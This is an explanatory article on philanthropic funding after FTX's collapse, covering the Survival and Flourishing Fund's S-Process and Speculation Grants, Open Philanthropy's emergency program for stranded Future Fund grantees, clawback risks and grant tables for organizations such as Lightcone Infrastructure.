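# The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn and the projects stranded by FTX's collapse, 2022–2023

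## The Future Fund's collapse and the funders that remained

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable program that funded work to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety research and defenses against pandemics. It was part of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and most of its money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and ended that November, when FTX went bankrupt and many grantees lost money they had been counting on.

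Other funders of the same work remained. The largest, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), is backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and opened an emergency program for Future Fund grantees. Another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), organizes grant recommendations for donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn gave to these fields both before and after FTX failed, so a grant he made in 2023 may have replaced lost FTX money or may be one he would have made anyway. Telling the two apart requires first knowing what the Future Fund had funded.

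### What the Future Fund paid for

The Future Fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million (Howcroft, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Reuters, 2023), and by September 1 it had awarded $160 million (Kahn, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, 2022). Some awards were never paid because the recipients declined them. The statistics website Our World in Data turned down an offer of $7.5 million, and the research organization MITRE declined $485,000 and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, Bloomberg News).

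The money went out by three routes. These are the figures for June 2022:

| Route | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million |
| Chosen by the fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million |

Regrantors were independent, part-time grantmakers with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. They found projects and recommended grants, which staff then checked, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Staff usually answered within 72 hours. The program began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. The FTX Future Fund (2022) said in its launch announcement that it was less likely to approve grants to organizations that were already standard targets for funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It wanted new people and projects. The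 fund's open call gave applicants three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund financed about 4 percent of them.

Regranting and the open call together made up nine-tenths of the Future Fund's grants but well under half of the money. The 119 grants of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million, while the 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million. A funder could therefore replace most of the Future Fund's money by taking over a few dozen large grants and still leave most of its grantees with nothing. Many of the small grantees were also unknown to other funders, because regrantors had looked for people the usual funders had missed.

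AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and about $20 million. Among the larger AI grants, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, Cornell University was awarded $1.5 million, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was awarded $1.25 million.

### November 2022

In early November 2022, the news outlet CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

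The Future Fund's team had resigned by then. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), published early on Friday the 11th, dates the resignation to Thursday the 10th, while Howcroft and Kahn both give the 11th. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote in their letter that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments.

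### Unpaid promises, clawbacks and lost renewals

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive. The figure comes from a single unnamed source, but it is a better measure of the immediate shortfall than the $160 million in awards, because the fund had already paid out part of that amount.

Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant that had not arrived by November. His college gave him until January 31 to find another source of funding. He found none, put his place on hold and left on February 1, Howcroft reports. Someone in his position might have had a claim against the FTX estate as an unsecured creditor if he had a binding agreement, but nobody knew whether anything would be left for such creditors.

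Grantees who had already been paid had to worry about clawbacks, which are demands by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money the company paid out. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel set out the rules within days, in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). US bankruptcy law lets an estate bring preference claims for payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which here meant from about August 11, 2022. For payments up to two years before the filing, the estate can bring a fraudulent conveyance claim, which alleges that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach and is harder to prove. A recipient who did nothing wrong can lose either kind of case. Separately, the estate had two years after the filing in which to sue.

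The pandemic-preparedness charity 1Day Sooner received $350,000 in August 2022, near the start of the 90 days before FTX's bankruptcy filing, and left the money unspent. It had also received $25,000 in May from North Dimension, one of the bankrupt FTX entities, and had already spent it.

The counsel thought the estate would probably ask such grantees to return recent payments. A commenter under the post had heard from lawyers that preference claims against Future Fund grantees were very unlikely. Another pointed out that a demand letter costs almost nothing to send, so the estate could be likely to ask for the money even if it was unlikely to win a claim. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, without naming the Future Fund. One student was trying to return more than $150,000 that spring. Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees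 had contacted, told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand and that many would wait before doing anything.

Waiting seems to have been right. The deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, as the same Open Philanthropy lawyer explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A grantee who faced no complaint by then, and had not signed an agreement extending the deadline, was safe under US law, though a recipient in New Zealand noted that he would be waiting six years. This complicates any count of replacement money. A project could be stranded because it had lost a promised grant or because it feared having to return one. Either kind could need help in 2023, but the second might end up keeping its FTX grant as well as the new money.

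Grantees also lost renewals that nobody had promised but that they had some reason to expect. The fund paid regrantors partly according to whether it later backed the projects they had seeded, and it had set aside more than $100 million for the regranting trial, less than a third of which had gone out by mid-June. Measured against the fund's plans, which relied on a fortune that turned out not to exist, the loss was at least $100 million a year and perhaps far more.

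### Tallinn and SFF

Tallinn made his money with Skype and has since invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, including the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. He invested in AI companies because he considers the technology a threat and hoped to steer it. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023).

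Tallinn had also lent money to Bankman-Fried years earlier. Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried's empire* (2022), which drew on documents and people familiar with the matter, put his loan to Alameda at $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. In March 2018, more than four years before FTX failed, another lender, Luke Ding, told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their loans. Semafor presents this as backers turning on a badly run firm. Tallinn wrote that he had never heard of any mismanagement, and that he called in the loans mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. The amount is fairly certain, since Bankman-Fried's own papers from 2018, the basis of Semafor's *Alameda Research lost money in its early days*, give the same figure. The motive is less certain, since Semafor's version is an inference and the other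 rests on Tallinn's word. (Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor, as both articles disclose.)

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the main channel for Jaan Tallinn's giving to nonprofits. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications, organizes their evaluation and publishes recommendations, while the donors decide what to give. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and co-founder of that charity, set SFF up with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method of choosing grants.

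### How the S-Process works

SFF evaluates applications through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Tallinn picks candidates to serve as judges, called Recommenders, and draws the final group partly at random. Six Recommenders served in the first round of 2023, according to SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

Each Recommender gives every application a marginal value function, a curve for how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant already has. In the version used before FTX's collapse, the Recommender set three things: the value of the first dollar, the total at which a further dollar does no good, and the bend of the curve in between. With a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

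m × (1 − x/c)

where m is the value of the first dollar, x the money the applicant has so far, and c the total at which the value reaches zero. The units are arbitrary. A Recommender who doubles every m changes nothing, because the software compares that person's numbers only with each other.

The Recommenders then take turns in the software, each giving a small sum ($1,000 in the real process) to whichever applicant their own curves rank highest at that moment. Money from the other Recommenders counts toward x, so nobody funds what a colleague has already covered.

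Suppose Ruth and Omar have $600,000 to allocate, half each, in steps of $100,000, and Ruth goes first. Three applicants could each use up to $500,000, and the curves are straight lines. The first dollar has these values:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Omar | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Ruth gives her first $100,000 to A, and Omar gives his to C. A's value to Ruth then drops to 8, which is still above B's 5, so she picks A again, and a third time at 6. C's value to Omar falls from 9 to 7.2 and then to 5.4, but it stays just ahead of B's, so he picks C each time. A and C get $300,000 each, and B gets nothing, although both Ruth and Omar rather like it.

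If the software had averaged the two sets of values first, B would have received $200,000 and C only $100,000. The S-Process favors projects that one Recommender is excited about, because Ruth's zero for C does not lower Omar's nine. SFF states this as a design goal, and it suits unusual projects that a committee would weaken or drop.

Ruth can still try to change Omar's mind. After submitting their first inputs, the Recommenders meet, vote on which disagreements are worth discussing, and revise their numbers until the last meeting ends. If Ruth persuades Omar to lower his first-dollar value for C from 9 to 6, the rerun gives A $300,000, B $100,000 and C $200,000.

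Each donor also sets value functions for the Recommenders, much as the Recommenders do for applicants, and so decides how much money each Recommender directs. If a donor trusts Ruth more and lets her direct $400,000 against Omar's $200,000, the result is the same as if she had won the argument, even though Omar still rates C at 9. In the first round of 2023, donors could also make some final adjustments of their own, and they remain free to fund things the process did not endorse.

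### What a Recommender thought of it

In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Zvi Mowshowitz described serving as a Recommender in a round that gave out $9.6 million, before FTX failed. He praised his colleagues, who he said tried not to game the system, but he had a long list of complaints about the system itself.

One was that applicants gain by asking for a lot. On the default straight line, if an applicant can plausibly use $1 million, the next dollar after $500,000 still looks half as valuable as the first. If it asks for $100,000, the value of another dollar falls to zero by $100,000. If A, Ruth's favorite, could use only $250,000, it would get $200,000 in the first run above, less than it asked for. Zvi thought the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group he admired, got too little money for this reason.

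Zvi also disliked that the curves stop at zero, because the software treats Ruth's opinion of C the same whether she thinks it useless or dangerous. He wanted Recommenders to be able to enter negative numbers that the others would see. He also wanted applicants with broad support to be funded first, before individual Recommenders spent their shares. Then nobody would have to hold back money for a shared favorite in case the others left it unfunded.

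He also worried about time. A few busy people had to judge many applicants, so they relied heavily on reputations, applicants with friends among the insiders had an edge, and some six- and seven-figure grants went through with very little investigation. He suggested paying assistants to look into every applicant beforehand. Part of this complaint reflected the conditions of that round, which he wrote had more money than good applications, so the judgment was close to pass or fail. The loss of the Future Fund would leave more applicants competing for the same money, and mistakes in ranking them would matter more.

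SFF did change one thing Zvi had objected to. The original rules let any Recommender keep a grant off the public list, which made silence look like endorsement, and his group voted to give up that power. By 2023, SFF's announcement used asterisks to mark grants that a Recommender wanted to disown publicly, though nobody used one that time. Zvi returned as a Recommender in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), so he can't have thought the process was hopeless. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the process and took part in the same early round, says in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he is proud of the work, but that SFF has been too risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants it allows for the method to reach its potential.

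The ordinary round was also slow for projects stranded in November 2022. It required applications, several meetings and a final tally before any money moved, and Kettnaker's college had given him until the end of January. SFF's faster option was the Speculation Grant, which one person could approve before a round was over.

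## Emergency money in the first months: Speculation Grants and Open Philanthropy's program

In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about 20 volunteers budgets totaling about $4 million for Speculation Grants, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. SFF called the volunteers Speculation Grantors at the time and now calls them Speculators. Tallinn provides the money. SFF expects Speculators to tell each other about their decisions.

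*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, a description the Survival and Flourishing Fund last updated in February 2025, gives about a week as the quickest time for a decision and sets no fixed limit on slower ones. A Speculator may wait until two weeks after applications close for the next round, to see who else applies. Applicants must first submit the full application for that round.

### An advance on the next round

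When the round ends, SFF subtracts what Speculators have already given. If a project has received a Speculation Grant of Y dollars and the round recommends Z dollars, SFF recommends a further

max(0, Z − Y)

Suppose a Speculator gives a stranded project $100,000. If the round later recommends $300,000, the project gets another $200,000, for the same total it would have received without the Speculator. If the round recommends only $60,000, the project gets nothing more but keeps its $100,000, which is $40,000 more than it would otherwise have received.

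So a Speculation Grant is an advance unless the Speculator gives more than the round awards. An advance can still save a project that would otherwise have to lay off its staff before the round ends. But whether a Speculation Grant from the winter of 2022 was extra money depends on what the same project got from the next round.

### How a round resets a Speculator's budget

SFF also uses the next round to decide how much each Speculator can recommend in grants afterward. In SFF's example, a Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the fictional Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. The budget is only an entry in a spreadsheet, and Alice never receives any money.

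The Recommenders' value functions then put a figure on her grant. On their scale the best dollar that Tallinn gives in the round is worth $1, so a $50,000 grant can be worth $50,000 at most. (If Alice is also a Recommender, SFF leaves out her numbers.) Say the grant comes out at $33,000. Tallinn chooses a total sum to hand back to the Speculators, and SFF divides it among them in proportion to the value of their grants. If he chooses three times the combined value of all the grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is

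$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

If Tallinn had handed back only the combined value, Alice would have finished with $183,000 for the same grant. So her budget depends on his enthusiasm for the program as well as her own judgment. The whole program grows when he hands back more than the Speculators gave out.

Alice can ignore all this and fund projects the Recommenders are unlikely to value. Some Speculators seem to have done so. SFF's undated list of 24 Speculation Grants, totaling $1.7 million, includes $20,000 for a cave exploration society and eight grants for mathematics, science and coding education, one of them $30,000 for a math circle in Eugene, Oregon.

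### The larger budgets, and doubts about them

After FTX collapsed, Tallinn doubled the Speculators' budgets. Many organizations had been emailing to ask for expedited money. On December 3, 2022, Critch advertised the program on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, where SFF had never announced it. His post for SFF put the combined budgets at about $10 million, "up from $4MM initially".

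Doubling $4 million gives only $8 million, so the budgets had most likely grown to about $5 million before Tallinn doubled them. He can enlarge them whenever the Speculators' grants are scored in a round. This is a guess, because Critch did not give the intermediate steps.

Larger budgets for Speculators did not necessarily mean more money from Tallinn. In the discussion of the doubling, one commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, the budget for SFF's main round was not increasing, and that the Speculation Grants would pull forward a larger share of the next round's money. The commenter may have been wrong about the main round's budget, but the deduction rule does pull money forward for any project that the round would have funded anyway. Another commenter thought that if few good groups applied, SFF could fund as it would in a normal year.

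Somebody else asked whether individuals could apply and was told that SFF could pay only charities and projects hosted by a charity, so it would suit few individuals. The person was referred to Nonlinear, a small nonprofit offering bridge funding, and to Open Philanthropy, which could pay individuals but seemed short of staff time. A student such as Kettnaker would have needed his college or another charity to take the money for him, as would any other Future Fund grantee without a charity behind them.

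Another suggestion was to reward people who had avoided FTX money because they had seen something wrong with the company. Otherwise, the emergency money would favor people who had been less careful. The point about incentives is fair, but a Speculator would have had trouble acting on it. Many projects had no FTX money because they had never thought of applying, and an applicant could easily claim foresight afterward.

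A commenter on Critch's post raised the most technical objection. A Speculator's score apparently cannot fall below zero, so a harmful grant is scored no worse than a useless one. The commenter imagined a very risky grant that would probably do harm overall but had a 10 percent chance of looking far better than everything else the Speculators had funded. Because SFF divides the returned budget in proportion to value, the Speculator who made that grant could then receive nearly all of it. If Tallinn were handing back $1.5 million, that chance would be worth almost $150,000 in future budget, against a cost of perhaps $50,000. A grant also needs only one Speculator's approval, so the most reckless Speculator would be the one to make it.

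Nobody replied. Zvi's complaint that Recommenders could not enter negative numbers in the S-Process concerns the same gap. In practice the danger is probably smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because a Speculator gains only influence from a bigger budget, and SFF warns that a badly rated grant can hurt both the recipient's and the Speculator's reputations. But these restraints are social, and the formula itself does not penalize harm.

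### What the Speculators gave

SFF marks Speculation Grants in the tables it publishes after each round. The figures below are totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), its announcement for the first half of 2023 and its announcement for the second half (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The last column shows the amount beyond what the projects would have received from the round anyway.

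| Round | Speculation Grants | Total | Above the round's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-H2 | 6 | $667,325 | $3,645 |
| 2023-H1 | 11 | $2,170,000 | $199,000 |
| 2023-H2 | 12 | $3,702,645 | about $1.73 million |

The 11 grants in the first half of 2023 went to 10 organizations, since the AI safety group FAR AI received two. SFF lists $13,645 for the Oxford China Policy Lab in both the second half of 2022 and the second half of 2023, which looks like a single grant listed twice. Without the repeat, the three rounds total about $6.5 million.

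Speculators do not seem to have rushed to spend their larger budgets. The $2.17 million in the round after 2022-H2 is about a fifth of the $10 million that Critch had reported. SFF does not date the individual grants, and some of the six in 2022-H2 may have come before FTX failed. Even if all six and the whole undated list count as emergency money, the total is $4.5 million, less than half of the $10 million. SFF may have left some Speculation Grants out of its tables, particularly those to projects that the Recommenders later rejected, but it would have had to leave out a great many to change this conclusion.

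Nearly all the Speculation Grant money in the first two rounds was an advance on what the recipients would have received later. Speculators added only about $200,000 to that amount across both rounds. The one large exception was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization that, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), had a $315,000 Speculation Grant when the round's recommendation was $116,000. Some recipients might not have lasted until the later money arrived, but SFF did not say which of them had lost FTX money or how close any of them came to closing.

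The pattern had changed by late 2023, when almost half of the Speculation money in that round exceeded the recommendations, even counting those of Lightspeed Grants, another program that Tallinn funded. The SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, had received $885,000 from Speculators, while the two programs together recommended about $346,000. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, had received $577,000, against a recommendation of $60,000 from Tallinn's money. The gap for the Centre doesn't prove that the Recommenders disagreed with the Speculator, because another donor in the round, the Future of Life Institute, was giving it $769,000. These grants came too late to provide much emergency relief after FTX's collapse in November 2022.

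One recipient on the undated list, 1Day Sooner, had certainly taken FTX money, a $350,000 Future Fund grant that it had left unspent. It received Speculation Grants of $50,000 and $25,000, but without dates, nobody can tell whether they were a response to the collapse.

The program has kept growing. In February 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reported about 40 Speculators with some $20 million between them. Applicants now need a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in a regular round, so Speculators do SFF's initial screening as well as providing quick money.

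### Open Philanthropy's call for stranded grantees

Open Philanthropy had acted earlier. On November 16, 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, it posted a call for applications on the EA Forum, aimed specifically at Future Fund grantees.

Open Philanthropy's call covered AI risk, biosecurity and efforts to build the longtermist community, meaning people who give special weight to humanity's long-term future. Grantees could apply if they had never received some or all of their promised money, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. People hurt by the collapse in other ways could also apply, such as those expecting money from a Future Fund grantee that planned to pass on part of its grant. Staff added in the comments that having months of savings did not rule anyone out, and that an organization unwilling to pay salaries with money it might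 have to return should apply too.

One applicant reported that Open Philanthropy's form asked people to attach what they had already sent the Future Fund and fill in only two new boxes, one in under 20 words and the other in under 150. Open Philanthropy later removed both boxes. It said it would try to answer by an applicant's own deadline, or within six weeks if the request was not urgent, but that borderline cases could take longer while it worked out its standards.

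A commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, so that they could spend the money they already had. The staff did not expect to offer this. Another commenter explained that a guarantee might backfire. If a philosophy student with no money or insurance negligently breaks someone's leg, the victim probably won't sue, but a victim is much more likely to sue if the student is insured. Similarly, a known guarantee from a rich foundation could have made small grantees worth suing.

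The same commenter saw some merit in the idea, because a guarantee costs money only if the estate collects, whereas a replacement grant costs the full amount at once. In hindsight, covering the grantees who waited out the November 2024 deadline for lawsuits might have cost little. A guarantee would not have helped people who thought they had a moral duty to return FTX money whatever the law required, and it could have prompted the estate to sue.

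Open Philanthropy said it would judge applications by the standard it used for its other longtermist grants, while considering the benefits of stability and continuity. It expected that standard to rise and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. But in an email that the forum user JanB reposted with permission, the blogger Scott Alexander told potential donors that he expected Open Philanthropy to be unusually willing to help even marginal charities, in order to protect effective altruism's reputation as a safe place to do charity work. He said he knew no more about this than anyone who had read the public posts. He also wrote that the former Future Fund team was advising Open Philanthropy, which would have spared it from investigating every project from scratch.

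### The pause and the higher bar

The call came while Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments, including those in AI safety and biosecurity. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its two chief executives, had announced the pause on November 10. Open Philanthropy would keep existing promises and still make some grants, mainly urgent ones that seemed very likely to meet the new standard. The emergency program operated under that exception, so a stranded project with a strong case and an early deadline could get an answer, while a more doubtful one had to wait for Open Philanthropy to decide what it could still afford.

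The pause ended around the turn of the year. In January, Karnofsky explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) how his staff had set the new funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which they would make a grant. They ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-associated funders, and sorted them into tiers. Then they worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5 percent real return, spending about 8 percent of the original capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5 percent uses it up in 50.

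Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and projects in the fifth only under certain conditions, such as needing little time to investigate. About 40 percent of its longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months, by dollar value, would have ranked in the top four tiers, and about 70 percent in the top five. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55 percent would have qualified for funding. He gave no figure for the FTX-associated grants, but if they were about as good as Open Philanthropy's, a little under half of that money would not have qualified.

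FTX's collapse was only one reason for the higher bar. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, and Karnofsky pointed in particular to the fall in the stock of Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook. More people were also seeking longtermist money. Even so, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before, and Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. Because more projects were competing for the money, a grant to a stranded project could mean turning down one that Open Philanthropy would previously have funded.

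Some commenters on the November announcement thought the bar for funding should rise only a little. One argued that the Future Fund's projects still had their people, plans and vetting and had lost only their money, so each new dollar should do an unusual amount of good. Another answered that FTX's approval did not make a project worth funding and that weak projects might never find another backer, and suggested exit grants of about three months to let people move on to something else. The disagreement was mainly about how far the Future Fund's choices should have been trusted. The speed of its regranting seems a good reason to look at the projects again before spending more.

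### What Open Philanthropy paid out

Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 to support career transition plans for individual Future Fund grantees, according to its grant page. It last changed the amount in March 2024. The figure excludes grants to organizations, which Open Philanthropy listed on other pages.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a total for the program. Berger's review of 2022 mentions the program but gives no amount. Five months after the call, a commenter asked about the number and value of its grants and got no answer there. The $753,162 is therefore a minimum, and the real total could be many times larger, since a single grant to an organization can easily exceed that amount.

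Individual researchers who had lost a promised grant were clearly better off applying to Open Philanthropy. A charity that needed money within days might have done better with SFF, if it could find one enthusiastic Speculator.

| | SFF's Speculation Grants | Open Philanthropy's program |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Charities and projects with a charity as host, whether or not they had lost FTX money | Future Fund grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building, including individuals |
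| Speed | About a week at best, with no fixed limit | Within six weeks if not urgent, sooner if urgent, longer for borderline cases |
| Who decided | Any one Speculator | Open Philanthropy's staff |
| Standard | The Speculator's own judgment, which the next round then scored | The usual longtermist standard, with a higher bar and some allowance for continuity |
| Known amounts | $0.67 million in 2022-H2 and $2.17 million in 2023-H1, nearly all of it advances | $753,162 for individuals' career transitions; no published total |

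## The SFF rounds of late 2022 and early 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was in the middle of a regular round when FTX failed. Applications for the second half of 2022 (2022-H2) were due on August 30, more than ten weeks before the bankruptcy. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) estimated that the round would distribute about $8 million by the end of November. A stranded project could still have applied late, but the evaluators had no obligation to read its application.

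### A round planned before the collapse

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 28 grants in that round, totaling $9.5 million and all funded by Tallinn. The Alignment Research Center received $2,179,000, almost a quarter of the money. The next largest grants were $1 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, $653,000 to the Topos Institute, and $546,000 to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Some other grants had little to do with the work that the Future Fund's collapse had left unfunded, including $482,000 to Pronatalist.org, which wants people to have more children.

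Tallinn may have settled the final amounts after FTX failed. The rules let him adjust the results at the end of the round, and SFF's undated announcement referred to 2022 as "this year", so the round must have finished by the end of December. The total was $1.5 million above the estimate but not unusually large. The grants on SFF's list add up to $9.8 million, $9.6 million and $8.7 million for the three previous rounds. If Tallinn added money for stranded projects, he probably did not add much.

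The collapse could also have changed the results without anyone planning a rescue, because the S-Process takes account of the money an applicant already has. Suppose an applicant could use $1 million and the Future Fund had promised it $500,000. If the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million, the applicant's next dollar is worth half as much as its first. Once the promise is worthless, the next dollar is worth the full amount again, and the software gives the applicant more. This would have happened only if the Recommenders held their last meeting after November 11 and updated their numbers. If they had finished earlier, they would have counted the Future Fund's promises as real money and given some applicants too little.

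Most of the round's six Speculation Grants were also too early to be emergency money. Applicants had to request them by August 23, and SFF expected to pay most of them by October 11. 1Day Sooner's two undated Speculation Grants, of $50,000 and $25,000, almost certainly came before the collapse too, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) had already listed $75,000 in Speculation Grants for the group in the first half of that year.

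### The first round after the collapse

Projects that had lost Future Fund money could apply to the next round, 2023-H1, by January 30, 2023. In its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to distribute about $10 million by the end of May, with most of the expedited money going out by March 14. Austin (2023) posted the results for other grantees and donors on April 30, in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*.

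In its main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 30 grants worth $20.5 million, twice its estimate and more than twice the total of any of the previous four rounds. The commenter who had believed in December that the main round's budget was not increasing was wrong.

Seven organizations received more than $1 million each, and together they took 63 percent of the money:

| Organization | Amount |
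|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, for its team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities | $3,247,000 |
| FAR AI (two grants) | $3,091,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 |
| Manifold Markets, a prediction market site | $1,241,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $1,159,000 |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety group | $1,098,000 |

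SFF did not explain why the round had doubled. The round had a second funder this time, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies. But SFF's full grant list credits 29 of the 30 grants to Tallinn alone and omits the other, so the institute's share is unclear.

The loss of the Future Fund is an obvious possible reason, since it left good projects looking for money. Another is the release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Lightcone attributes much of LessWrong's record traffic in 2023 to the interest in AI that followed. A donor who had worried about AI for years might well have given more that spring even if FTX had survived.

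### Recipients with Future Fund money

Nine organizations on the Future Fund's public record also received SFF grants in one or both of these rounds:

| Organization | Future Fund | SFF 2022-H2 | SFF 2023-H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $15,000,000 | $200,000 | none |
| Ought | $5,000,000 | none | $358,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,733,000 |
| Manifold Markets | $1,500,000 | none | $1,241,000 |
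| Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 | $2,179,000 | $3,247,000 |
| Legal Priorities Project | $1,180,000 | $115,000 | none |
| Center for Election Science | $300,000 | $437,000 | none |
| AI Impacts | $250,000 | $546,000 | none |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | $75,000 | none | $291,000 |

An organization that had grants from both SFF and the Future Fund did not necessarily use SFF's money to replace FTX's. The Future Fund had already paid some of its grants to these organizations, and the two funders sometimes supported different work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had Future Fund money for events and podcasts about immigration, while SFF paid for its work on AI governance.

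The share of SFF's money going to these organizations also fell after the collapse, from 47 percent in 2022-H2 to 33 percent in 2023-H1, although the amount rose from $4.5 million to $6.9 million. If SFF had set out to rescue Future Fund grantees, the share should have gone up. This is only a rough test, because the Future Fund's public list has just over 110 entries, fewer than half of its grants.

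Manifold Markets is one of the grantees for which SFF most plausibly replaced Future Fund money. SFF gave it $343,000 in the first half of 2022 and more than three times as much in 2023, which was close to its Future Fund total. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, received only 7 percent as much from SFF as the Future Fund had awarded it. Nonlinear, 1Day Sooner, the Israeli research group ALTER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance had money from both funders in 2022, but none received a grant in either of the next two SFF rounds. SFF lists only successful applicants, so they may not have applied.

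The Future Fund's public list also includes dozens of individuals, many with grants of $25,000 to $50,000 for a few months of research or study. None of them appears by name among SFF's recipients in these rounds. One of them, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had a $380,000 Future Fund award for research on AI risk, was a Recommender in 2023-H1.

The table leaves out the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that had helped start SFF. BERI had a $100,000 Future Fund grant to hire an operations employee, while its SFF money went to joint projects with university research groups. It later returned everything it had received from FTX.

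### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone had relied on SFF long before it took any money from FTX. LessWrong received $1,055,000 through SFF in the first half of 2021, and Lightcone received $880,000 in the second half, of which $500,000 came from another donor, the Casey and Family Foundation. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

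The Future Fund's $2 million award was for LessWrong, events and an office for effective altruist organizations. FTX sent the money in March 2022 and a further $2.9 million by October, according to a press account of court filings reproduced by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The money went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the charity that legally hosted Lightcone. FTX also provided a $1 million deposit for a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone was buying and later turned into a conference venue called Lighthaven.

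Lightcone had spent or committed the FTX money by the time of the collapse. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote on the EA Forum that it ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter. He had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. SFF made a grant without specifying what it was for, and Habryka said it was barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

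The $1,733,000 from SFF in 2023-H1 therefore probably kept Lightcone going, but Lightcone could have expected much of it anyway. The grant was $733,000 more than SFF's previous one, but the whole round had doubled, so Lightcone's share fell from 10 percent to 8 percent. SFF gave it another $410,000 in the second half of 2023. Two other donors, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each that year, almost as much between them as SFF. Even so, Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

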